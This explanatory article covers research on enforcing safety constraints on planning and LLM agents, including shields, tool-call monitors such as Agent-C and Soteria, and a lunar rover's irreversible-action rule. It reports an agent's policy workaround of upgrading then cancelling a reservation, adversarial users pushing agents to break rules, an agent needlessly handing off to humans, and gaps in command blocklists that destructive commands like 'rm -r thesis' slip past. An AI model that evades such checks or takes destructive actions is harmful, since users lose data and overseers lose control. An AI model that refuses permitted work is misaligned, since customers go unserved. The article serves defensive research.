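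In the classification test, which had a 70% target, small changes in the weight had abrupt effects. The 14 smallest weights left the probability between about 50% and 54%, while the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The penalty weight for the SafeLife agents was similarly hard to tune.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make it easier to hold designers accountable. Raising a limit from zero unsafe answers to ten is plainly a change of policy, whereas reducing a penalty weight also relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning.

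These experiments involved classifiers, not agents whose actions change the world. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data, whichever method its designers use. They also accept that penalties may be better for harms with no clear threshold.

### Translating plain rules into formal ones

A user who can write "back up the thesis before you delete it" may not know how to express this in PDDL3. A language model could translate the rule, but the translation can fail in two ways. If it breaks the grammar of PDDL3, the planner reports an error. If it follows the grammar but has the wrong meaning, the planner simply obeys it. For example, a model might produce this constraint:

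```
(sometime-before (thesis-on-tape) (not (thesis-on-disk)))
```

The constraint has its two conditions in the wrong order. It requires the thesis to leave the disk before a copy appears on tape, so the agent can't make a backup first. The agent can still delete the thesis without a backup, because the constraint applies only if there is a tape copy. A planner looking for the shortest plan would therefore delete the thesis.

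*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produce usable PDDL. In its benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, a model reads an English description of a planning problem and writes the problem file, which lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. The paper tested three versions of each model on 1,000 problems: the original, the model after training on correct examples, and the trained model with up to five rounds of repair. In each round, the model received error messages from the planner and from a program that checks the file.

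Each cell in the table gives the percentages for these three versions in order. The last column gives the facts that appear in both the model's file and the correct file as a percentage of all the facts that appear in either.

| Model | Files with correct grammar | Solvable files, of those | Overlap with the correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 86 → 85 | 10 → 80 → 81 | 53 → 83 → 83 |
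| Qwen3 8B | 82 → 82 → 83 | 25 → 77 → 79 | 62 → 81 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 85 → 89 → 90 | 32 → 55 → 58 | 34 → 55 → 57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70 → 67 → 79 | 38 → 30 → 38 | 40 → 29 → 32 |

The original models usually wrote grammatical files, but a planner could solve only 10% to 38% of these. Training greatly improved three of the four models and made the other worse. Repair added little for the first two models. Larger problems were harder. Even with repair, a planner could solve only about 42% of the files for problems with 40 objects, and an ordinary computer holds far more than 40 files.

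All four models were small, so the strongest current models may do much better. But the benchmark didn't test safety rules, and its task was easier than translating a user's own rules. A program had generated the English descriptions from the correct PDDL files, listing every fact in a fixed form, and a separate file already defined the actions and the vocabulary.

Safety rules pose an extra problem, because a solvable file isn't necessarily a safe one. If a model leaves out a road between two towns, the planner may find that no truck can get through, and the model can use this information to add the road. If the model leaves out a prohibition, the file remains solvable and may become easier to solve, so the planner reports no error. Repair could also remove a correct rule. When the tape drive is broken and there are no logs to compress, a constraint that protects the thesis makes the disk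 job unsolvable, and a model instructed to make the file solvable might delete that constraint.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour for agents based on language models. They call specification the bottleneck. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL had the correct meaning, though this range is a rough guide at best because it comes from a single benchmark. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

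Users who can't read PDDL3 could still catch some mistakes by looking at plans. Before the agent acts, the planner could show them a few plans that the translated rule permits and a few that it forbids. The faulty constraint above, for example, would permit a plan that deletes the thesis without a backup and forbid one that makes a backup first.

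## Systems that combine a learned planner with constraints

Even if a rule is translated correctly, a language model may not follow it, because nothing in how the model writes a plan prevents violations. Combined systems let the model propose plans or actions and use formal constraints to train the model, to check its plan before it acts, or to check each action. The survey by Dantas and colleagues groups methods in much the same way. It also covers methods in which a second language model judges the plan. These require no formal rules, but they don't prove anything about the plan.

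### Constraints as a training signal

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this idea, in which a separate program, the bolt, is added to a reinforcement-learning agent. The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In one example, a robot learns to serve refreshments at a party under the rule that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and minors get no alcohol. The robot can't tell people apart or remember who has had what, but the bolt has its own sensors and can. The bolt tracks the rule with an automaton. After each step, it sends the robot the automaton's current state and gives an extra reward when the events so far satisfy the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy from these signals.

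Designers have to scale the restraining bolt's rewards to those of the task, just as they would set a penalty weight, or the robot may still serve alcohol to a minor. De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the agent conforms to the bolt's specifications "as much as possible".

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses constraints to train language models that generate plans. Each model takes a planning problem with PDDL3 constraints and outputs a list of actions. The problems come from four domains.

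| Domain | Task | Example of a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Block 1 is on the table before block 2 is |
| Ferry | Carry cars between places | The ferry visits certain places before it delivers each car |
| Grippers | Move objects between rooms with a two-handed robot | One of the grippers never carries anything |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | Each worker enters the tool shed at most once |

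The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate plans that the classical planner OPTIC found and a validation program checked. In the second, which uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight plans for each problem. The validation program checks them, and each plan receives a reward that depends on how it failed.

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
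| The plan reaches the goal and obeys every constraint | 1 |
| The plan doesn't reach the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| An action's precondition is false | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| The plan breaks a safety constraint | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| The program can't read the plan | −1 |

Breaking a safety constraint therefore ranks below every other failure of a readable plan. Within each range, the reward depends on how far the plan got. If OPTIC's plan has *L* steps and the model's plan breaks a constraint at step *t*, the reward is

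−0.9 + 0.3 · *t*/*L*.

With *L* = 10, a violation at step 2 earns −0.84 and one at step 8 earns −0.66. Two of Fan and colleagues' ranges overlap, although they say that a more serious type of failure always earns less than a milder one. A plan with a false precondition at step 9 earns −0.33, which is more than the −0.4 earned by a plan that runs to the end without achieving any part of the goal.

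GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the group:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*₈)/8.

Plans with a positive *A*ᵢ become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that seven of the eight plans break a constraint at step 2 and the eighth breaks one at step 8. The average is about −0.82, so *A*ᵢ is about 0.16 for the eighth plan, and training makes this unsafe plan more likely. That may help the model eventually find a safe plan, but a planner with a hard constraint would have rejected all eight. Using a constraint as a reward changes how likely each plan is but no longer guarantees that the next plan will obey the constraint.

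Fan and colleagues tested the models on 50 new problems in each domain. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, the model after imitation, and the model after GRPO.

| Model and domain | Successful plans | Plans that broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Blocksworld | 2 → 70 → 88 | 0 → 2 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Ferry | 0 → 86 → 96 | 0 → 10 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Grippers | 2 → 92 → 98 | 46 → 4 → 2 |
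| Qwen3-14B, Spanner | 0 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Llama-8B, Blocksworld | 0 → 50 → 78 | 0 → 2 → 2 |
| Llama-8B, Ferry | 0 → 80 → 88 | 0 → 16 → 4 |
| Llama-8B, Grippers | 0 → 66 → 82 | 16 → 8 → 2 |
| Llama-8B, Spanner | 0 → 92 → 94 | 0 → 0 → 0 |

The original models mostly had low violation rates because their plans failed earlier, through bad formatting or a false precondition. As the plans got further, violations in the Ferry domain rose to 10% and 16% in two models, and GRPO then reduced them. A third model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern in Blocksworld, where its violations rose from 2% to 10% and then fell to 4%.

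These tests were small. With 50 problems, one plan accounts for 2% of the results, and a model that breaks no constraints in the test could still have a true violation rate of several per cent. The problems were new but came from the four domains used in training, and the Blocksworld ones had at most six blocks. When Fan and colleagues described the problems in English instead of PDDL3, Qwen3-14B's average success rate fell from 95.5% to 84%, and its violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%.

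Fan and colleagues argue that language models can also help where classical planners are too slow. They compared three planners on 48 problems of increasing difficulty in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

| Planner | Blocksworld problems solved | Grippers problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 48 |
| OPTIC | 22 | 31 |
| Fast Downward | 13 | 7 |

Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which took about 102 seconds per problem, because the problems were too hard for the models they had trained. GPT-5.2 is a much larger model from OpenAI that had not been through this training, so the comparison is evidence that large language models can plan, but not that training with constraints makes a small model faster or better than a classical planner.

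Checking a trained model's plans before they are used can restore the guarantee. Fan and colleagues combined Qwen3-14B with SafePilot, a system that checks each plan and has the model try again until the plan is valid. The trained model succeeded on 97.5% of problems and needed 1.16 attempts on average, while the original model succeeded on only 25% and needed 4.13. The check keeps invalid plans from being used, but the model must still be able to produce a valid one.

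### Proving a plan before the agent acts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, Soteria, that checks plans for agents that use tools, for example to look up an airline reservation or issue a refund. Before Soteria handles any requests, a language model reads the company's rules and the tool descriptions and drafts formal versions of both, which people then correct. Each tool gets a contract that states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. Other rules cover several calls, such as which call must come first.

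For each request, a language model writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys the contracts and rules. The plan has to branch because the agent can't determine whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation until it looks up the reservation.

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. In He and colleagues' simplified version of the airline's rules, the agent must first check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights, and can cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

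1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the number of hours since the booking.
3. If it is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan omits the check on the flights. The formal version of that rule is

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c*′: No-Flown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id ∧ *c*′.result = true.

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call to the tool No-Flown that confirmed no flight had been taken on that reservation. To test this, Soteria adds an imaginary log of tool calls to the plan, and Dafny checks every path through the plan. On the path that ends in cancellation, the log contains a call to Cancel but none to No-Flown, so the proof fails and Soteria reports to the model which rule the plan breaks.

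Adding a call to No-Flown is not enough to repair the plan, because the tool might return "false". The plan also has to branch on the answer:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Call No-Flown. If the result is false, refuse.
3. Calculate the number of hours since the booking.
4. If it is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

Every path that reaches Cancel now includes a call to No-Flown that returned "true", so the proof succeeds. All this happens before the agent calls any tool.

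Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck. If step 4 cancelled bookings less than 24 hours old and refused those more than 24 hours old, a booking exactly 24 hours old would fit neither branch, and Soteria would reject the plan.

Soteria has a library of proven sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, so the model doesn't have to write every plan from scratch. A larger plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool. He and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on airline requests with and without the library, allowing eight retries. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks, and the median plan had 8 steps. Without it, 38 of 60 passed, and the median was 11 steps.

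The proof holds only if the contracts describe the tools correctly, just as a classical planner's guarantees hold only if its domain model is correct. Soteria can detect some errors because it compares each tool's result with the contract and stops if they don't match. It would still miss a tape drive that falsely reports success.

### Shields

A proof covers the plan, but the language model carrying it out may call a different tool. Soteria therefore also checks each call before it takes effect. Researchers had already used this approach with learning agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, called a shield, that either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

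In their main example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank could reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100 litres before the agent can close it. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres.

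The program that builds the shield works out such limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states. Every such state has at least one permitted action, so the agent always has a safe option if the shield's model of the environment is right. The model can be rough. For the tank, it has to include the limits on the flow of water, but it can leave out the heater, whose energy use the agent is trying to reduce.

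The shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent gets the reward for the replacement, the agent may learn that choosing the unsafe action leads to reward. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for such choices, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them.

Researchers are still developing shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training starts. A model of everything that might happen would be much harder to build for a language-model agent with access to a whole computer.

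### Blocking a language model's tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks tool calls without such a model. Agent-C records every call and its result, and compares this record with rules such as "Before showing the details of an order, identify the customer and confirm that the order is theirs." A rule can also refer to the company's database. For example, refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, so Agent-C looks up how the customer paid.

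When the language model writes a tool call, Agent-C takes these steps:

1. It adds the proposed call to the record.
2. A solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true together, determines whether any continuation of the record could satisfy all the rules.
3. If one could, the agent makes the call.
4. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message for the model.

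Agent-C can erase just the rejected part of the text and continue from there if the model is open, but it has to send the whole request again if the model is closed. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-8B, erasing the rejected part used up to 40% fewer input tokens (words or parts of words) than resending the request.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the record consistent with the rules. They tested Agent-C on 115 simulated retail requests and 50 airline requests. The table gives percentages for each model alone and then with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent broke no rule.

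| Model and test | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38 → 100 | 26 → 53 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35 → 100 | 17 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93 → 100 | 77 → 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70 → 100 | 42 → 44 |
| GPT-5, retail | 92 → 100 | 71 → 74 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71 → 100 | 38 → 43 |

The weaker model improved the most. In a separate test with users who tried to make the agent break the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail cases without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

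Agent-C's solver differs from a shield because it checks only whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, not whether the tools could produce that continuation or whether the model would choose it. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could close it later. If the model then tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C can report an error, but it can't make the model close the file.

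### How a plan helps a blocked agent

A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Suppose that in the disk job the agent may delete a folder only after copying it to tape, and that the tape can be written only once. The agent copies 10 GB of old downloads to the tape and deletes them from the disk. It then tries to delete the 60 GB thesis, and the monitor blocks the call. The thesis is safe, but the tape is used up and the disk is still too full. The monitor didn't block any earlier calls because none of them broke a rule.

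If Soteria's rules recorded that the tape can be written to only once, the proof would fail for any plan that needs to write to it twice. The model would get this result while it could still use the tape for the thesis.

Soteria's monitor checks the agent's previous calls and its proposed call against the rules. Suppose the agent looks up reservation RES123 and then immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor blocks the call and returns a message saying that the agent must call No-Flown first. The agent can also see the remaining steps of its plan, which Soteria shortens as results come in. The agent calls No-Flown, gets the answer "true", and can return to the plan.

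If Dafny has proved the whole plan, a block means the model has departed from it, and the plan shows which calls should have come next. If no proof succeeded within the retry limit, Soteria uses the plan that came closest to being proved and warns the model about the rules Dafny couldn't prove. The monitor still blocks violations, but the plan is then a less reliable guide. When the plan offers no alternative to a blocked call, the model has to work out what to do without it.

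A plan also helps with rules about what the agent must do later, such as reading a file back after writing it, because blocking a call can't make the agent do a step it skipped. Soteria's proof requires every path through the plan to include the later step, and the monitor checks for missing steps when the task ends.

Soteria normally lets the agent make calls that aren't in the plan, as long as they break no rule. Its strict mode permits only the planned calls. If the customer asks about a second reservation during the cancellation, strict mode blocks the agent from looking it up, even though the lookup is harmless.

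*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that gives similar guidance without a formal proof. A language model tracks the agent's progress through a fixed chart of the company's procedures. When the agent attempts a change that isn't allowed at its current position in the chart, the system removes the call and the model advises the agent on how to continue. This advice can be wrong in ways that a formal proof would rule out.

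### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline requests, 114 retail requests, and 43 longer jobs with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with four alternatives. The first gave the model the rules in its instructions. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against formal rules but have no proven plan. He and colleagues didn't include Agent-C.

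With Soteria, the agent broke no rules in any task, whichever of the four models it used. No alternative avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks on any of the three sets. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
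| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail requests. Without Soteria, this model often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected kind of change in 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it had a plan that named the next step.

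He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off, but the Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the jobs without any checks, counting those in which it broke a rule, and 18.6% with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer with Soteria. Some of the rules require precautions, such as reading a file back after writing it, so an agent can break them without doing damage. Someone who cares more about the finished job than about those precautions might prefer the agent without Soteria.

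To see which parts mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline requests.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: completed without a violation | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without a proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proof | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With proof and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

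The proof of the plan prevented few violations by itself, because the model could still depart from the plan. The monitor eliminated the violations. The test didn't include a version with Soteria's monitor but no plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan helped agents recover from a block. AgentSpec is the closest substitute for that version, because He and colleagues translated the same rules into its format. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec completed 50% of the airline tasks without a violation, and Soteria completed 60%. When they ran this comparison five times, allowing only three retries for Soteria's plans, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and Soteria 50.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

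Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline request cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without checks. For the Toolathlon jobs, which need only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Obeying the rules and avoiding side effects

He and colleagues measured violations against the same formal rules that Soteria enforces, so an agent could get a perfect score and still cause side effects that those rules don't prohibit. While examining the results, they found that they had translated some rules wrongly and left others out, and they corrected these errors.

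In one of the airline tasks, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the airline permits cancellation of business-class bookings. GPT-5.4-mini, working without Soteria, upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the airline's policy doesn't allow, and say Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't called No-Flown. But none of their 24 formal airline rules forbids the upgrade. An agent could upgrade and cancel the reservation without breaking any of them if it paid with a card from the customer's profile, looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, and called No-Flown before cancelling.

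The Toolathlon rules have similar gaps for file deletion. One rule bans terminal commands that contain `rm -rf` or one of three similar strings. Another bans commands that contain `rm` and a file ending such as `.docx` or `.pdf`. An agent could run `rm -r thesis`, which deletes the whole folder, without breaking either rule. The rules would also permit `rmdir /s /q d:\`, the Windows command that erased the photographer's drive in 2025. Even if the rules banned both commands, an agent could still delete the `thesis` folder with `find thesis -delete`.

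## How combined systems behave in new situations

A rule about facts, such as "a copy of the thesis must exist", covers more situations than a ban on particular commands, but it can also fail in at least five ways when something differs from what the designers expected.

| What goes wrong | Example in the disk job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has no symbol in the domain model | The agent moves the thesis to a folder that another program empties every night | The planner accepts the plan |
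| The system misreads a fact | The catalogue lists a tape copy that a colleague has since overwritten | The planner accepts the deletion |
| An action has an effect the domain model omits | Copying the thesis to tape erases a colleague's backup | The planner accepts the copying |
| No plan satisfies every rule | The rules protect both the thesis and the logs, and nothing else on the disk is large enough | The planner finds no plan |
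| The rule drops out of the agent's working text | A summary keeps "free 50 GB" but omits "keep the thesis" | A language model may propose the deletion |

The planner gives a warning only when no plan satisfies every rule. In the other cases, everything looks normal until the damage is done.

### Harms without a symbol

Suppose the agent can move files to a scratch folder on a shared server, which empties the folder every midnight. Moving the thesis there frees 60 GB with one action and scores 9, one point more than making a backup first. Weld and Etzioni's constraint requires every file to remain a file or be on tape, and the moved thesis is still a file. The domain model has no fluent for the nightly clean-up, so the planner accepts the plan, and the server deletes the thesis that night.

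Other methods that use the same model fail too. A planner that minimises changed facts counts only the change in the thesis's location. One that protects the owner's goals allows the move, because in the model the owner can still open the thesis. Relative reachability gives the move a small penalty, because in the model the agent can always move the thesis back.

Learning the domain model from data could make such failures more or less likely. Klassen and colleagues list six reasons why a goal may leave out something people care about:

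- The person doesn't think of the side effect.
- The person misunderstands a fluent, such as how small an object must be to count as `small`.
- The person doesn't know that a relevant fluent exists.
- The domain model has no fluent for the side effect.
- The domain model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on this.
- The person expects the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense.

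People who build a domain model by hand know its fluents and may think of the vase while describing the room, but someone who receives a model learned from data hasn't done that work. Klassen and colleagues also expect learned models could bring planning to more untrained users, who may state goals in ordinary language and assume the planner understands them as a person would.

On the other hand, a learned model may have a very large vocabulary. If one of its fluents records the nightly clean-up, the planner can detect that the thesis would disappear, even if the user has never heard of the scratch folder. This requires learning algorithms that record more effects than the task needs. If the fluent is missing, the planner could offer several different plans, and a user who knows about the server might reject the dangerous one. Klassen and colleagues also suggest monitoring which side effects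 have occurred during a plan, as well as whether the goal is still achievable. They wrote a position paper and didn't test how often learned models would help or hurt.

*SCOPE* (2026), which compares planning methods in fixed, changing and open-ended environments, gives some evidence that missing symbols are a practical problem. Methods that rely on a classical planner benefit from exact search in fixed environments, where the symbols are fairly complete. They become brittle in open-ended environments, where objects keep turning out to have uses the original symbols don't cover.

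### Learned limits on new patients

A learned penalty doesn't need a symbol for every harm, but it may be right only under the conditions in which the agent trained. If every valuable file in training was in the home folder, the agent may learn to leave that folder alone rather than to protect files that have no copy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn this kind of proxy goal. In their grid worlds, training on randomly varied environments still produced such agents, but concentrating training on environments where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result made them less common.

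In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how well learned safe behaviour carries over to new patients. They tested eight algorithms for constrained MDPs, which recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Three of the algorithms enforce the constraints by penalising violations. For each age group and type of diabetes, Kwon and colleagues trained the algorithms on one patient and tested them on others.

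With seven of the eight algorithms, the training patients' blood glucose was in the target range 83% to 89% of the time. For new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%. The eighth did badly with both groups, at 37% and 39%. A penalty can fail when the agent's options or rewards change, but here only the patients' bodies differed, in ways the agent couldn't observe directly.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A learned model uses the patient's recent readings to forecast how glucose would respond to each option, and the shield makes options with dangerous forecasts less likely to be recommended. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield increased time in range by about 14 percentage points with the two algorithms that gained most. For type 1 diabetes, the average gain was 6 points.

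A shield with fixed, hand-written thresholds often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses that pushed glucose too low, then recommended meals that raised it again. It sometimes worked better than the forecasting shield when the underlying algorithm was very poor, because the forecasting shield only adjusts the probabilities of the algorithm's own recommendations. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

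### Proof before irreversible actions

Better forecasts don't help an agent that is wrong about the present state. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this by requiring more evidence for actions that the agent can't undo. The study simulates a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole.

In one mission, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is broken. The only suitable working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to get, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon.

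Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if the rover can't return to the earlier state using only reversible actions, assuming those actions work as intended. Astronauts could replace the damaged connector, but the rover can't, so the removal is irreversible for the rover. The only other irreversible action is handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination.

Thoth, the program that controls the rover, marks every fact as true, false or undecided. It starts with a few trusted facts, such as the positions of the units. After that, only measurements can settle a fact, and an inconclusive measurement makes it undecided again. Nothing in the inventory counts as settled, and neither does anything the language model asserts. Thoth then applies a rule called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, or AKR:

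- A reversible action can go ahead unless the rover knows that one of its preconditions is false.
- An irreversible action can go ahead only if the rover knows that all of its preconditions are true.

The rover can therefore look for a spare where the inventory lists it. If the shelf is empty, the rover has lost some time and must check its assumptions before relying on them again.

If the language model proposes an irreversible action while a set *U* of its preconditions is undecided, Thoth looks for the cheapest measurements that will settle them:

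*c*\*(*U*) = min Σ *c*(σᵢ),

where *c*(σᵢ) is the time that measurement σᵢ takes. Together, the measurements must cover every fact in *U*, and each must start before its deadline. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, and asking Earth for permission takes 308.5. If Earth sets after 925 seconds, the request must start by 616.5. Suppose an action needs both measurements and the model proposes it at 613 seconds. Reading the plate first would delay the request until 618.7 seconds, so Thoth sends the request first. If no order of measurements works, the rover stops and reports which action it can't safely take.

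Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the language model proposes and however many inventory entries are wrong. The proof assumes that the action model is correct. This means that actions change only the facts listed as their effects, and that only certain equipment facts can change by themselves, but never between the last reading and the action. The proof also assumes that conclusive measurements are true.

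AKR protects against misread facts, but not against harms that no symbol represents or effects missing from the model. Under AKR's definition, moving the thesis to the scratch folder is reversible because the agent has a command for moving it back, so the agent could move it without checking anything.

### How the rover performed

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two simpler rules, one that lets every action go ahead on assumptions and one that requires proof for every action. In the first test, a search program planned in a simplified simulation, with deliberate planning errors and false inventory entries. A hazardous action is an irreversible one that the rover takes while a precondition is false.

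| Rule | Hazardous actions in 21,000 trials with accurate sensors |
|---|---|
| Assumptions allowed for every action | In about 7% of trials |
| AKR | None |
| Proof required for every action | None |

Huang and colleagues examined all 2,033 trials, some with faulty sensors, in which the rover acted on assumptions and did something hazardous. False inventory entries caused the hazardous action in only 12. In 1,405 others the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in the remaining 616 a check had been inconclusive.

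AKR still took no hazardous action when its sensors had error rates of up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of every 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and 4 of every 1,000 at 10%. The sensors in a more detailed simulation were wrong 0.7% of the time, which suggests a comfortable margin if errors are independent, as they were in the error-rate trials. But a shadow at the lunar pole could spoil several readings at once.

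Requiring proof for every action was just as safe, but could leave the rover stuck. The rover needs an empty gripper to read a serial plate. If it is holding something, it has to put it down first, but this rule allows it to use only a support that it knows is free, and it may need to read a plate to find that out. On the missions that the search program could solve, the rover completed 626 of 627 trials when the planner made no errors, but only 561 when every plan with an irreversible action contained an error. Under AKR, the rover doesn't get stuck this way because it can try a support without checking it.

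In the more detailed simulation, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the planning. Over 58 runs with AKR, it proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, and the researchers inserted another four. Thoth withheld all 23. In 36 runs that allowed assumptions for every action, the rover carried out 21 such proposals, and 8 of them were hazardous. Six times it handed over cargo at a stand that was already occupied, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

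The checks added some time. In the nine missions attempted under all three rules, the median run took 991 seconds with AKR, 801 with assumptions for every action and 1,098 with proof for every action. These times exclude the language model's computing time, which added a median of 744 seconds to a run with AKR.

Huang and colleagues also tested two established ways to control spacecraft. PLEXIL follows procedures that engineers write in advance. EUROPA plans with a hand-written domain model and uses PLEXIL to carry out the plan. The arrows in the table show the results before and after engineers revised the procedures or the model.

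| Missions | AKR | PLEXIL | EUROPA with PLEXIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar jobs | 19 of 21 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Unforeseen problems | 17 of 18 | 0 of 6 → 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 → 6 of 6 |
| A second fault during the repair | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Wrong inventory | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The original procedures predictably failed on the unforeseen problems because they had no steps for them. The revised versions are a fairer comparison and completed 10 of 12 missions. But engineers had to diagnose each problem first, and the revisions took 39 minutes for PLEXIL and 224 minutes for EUROPA. On familiar jobs, the hand-written systems succeeded about as often as AKR and completed deliveries in less than half the time.

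Five of AKR's ten unsuccessful runs ended because an item had fallen where the rover couldn't pick it up. Picking up and putting down count as reversible because the definition covers only successful attempts. The rover can therefore act on assumptions even when an accident during the action could have permanent effects.

### Constraints that emerge during a task

Thoth's designers listed the preconditions of every action in advance, but a household assistant may learn of a constraint only when somebody objects to its plan. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in this situation, using 307 household tasks. Some constraints concern what is available, such as "there is no iron at home", and others concern the user's wishes, such as avoiding tools that generate high heat. In the main test, each task had about 20 constraints of the first type and 22 of the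 second.

The model starts without knowing any of these constraints. It proposes a plan, and a simulated user tells it which constraints the plan breaks. The model then revises the plan until no constraints are broken, it runs out of turns, or two plans in a row break only constraints it has already been told about. A task counts as a success only if the final plan also gets good ratings for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

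| Model | Ended with a plan that broke no constraint | Succeeded | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% | 0.39 |
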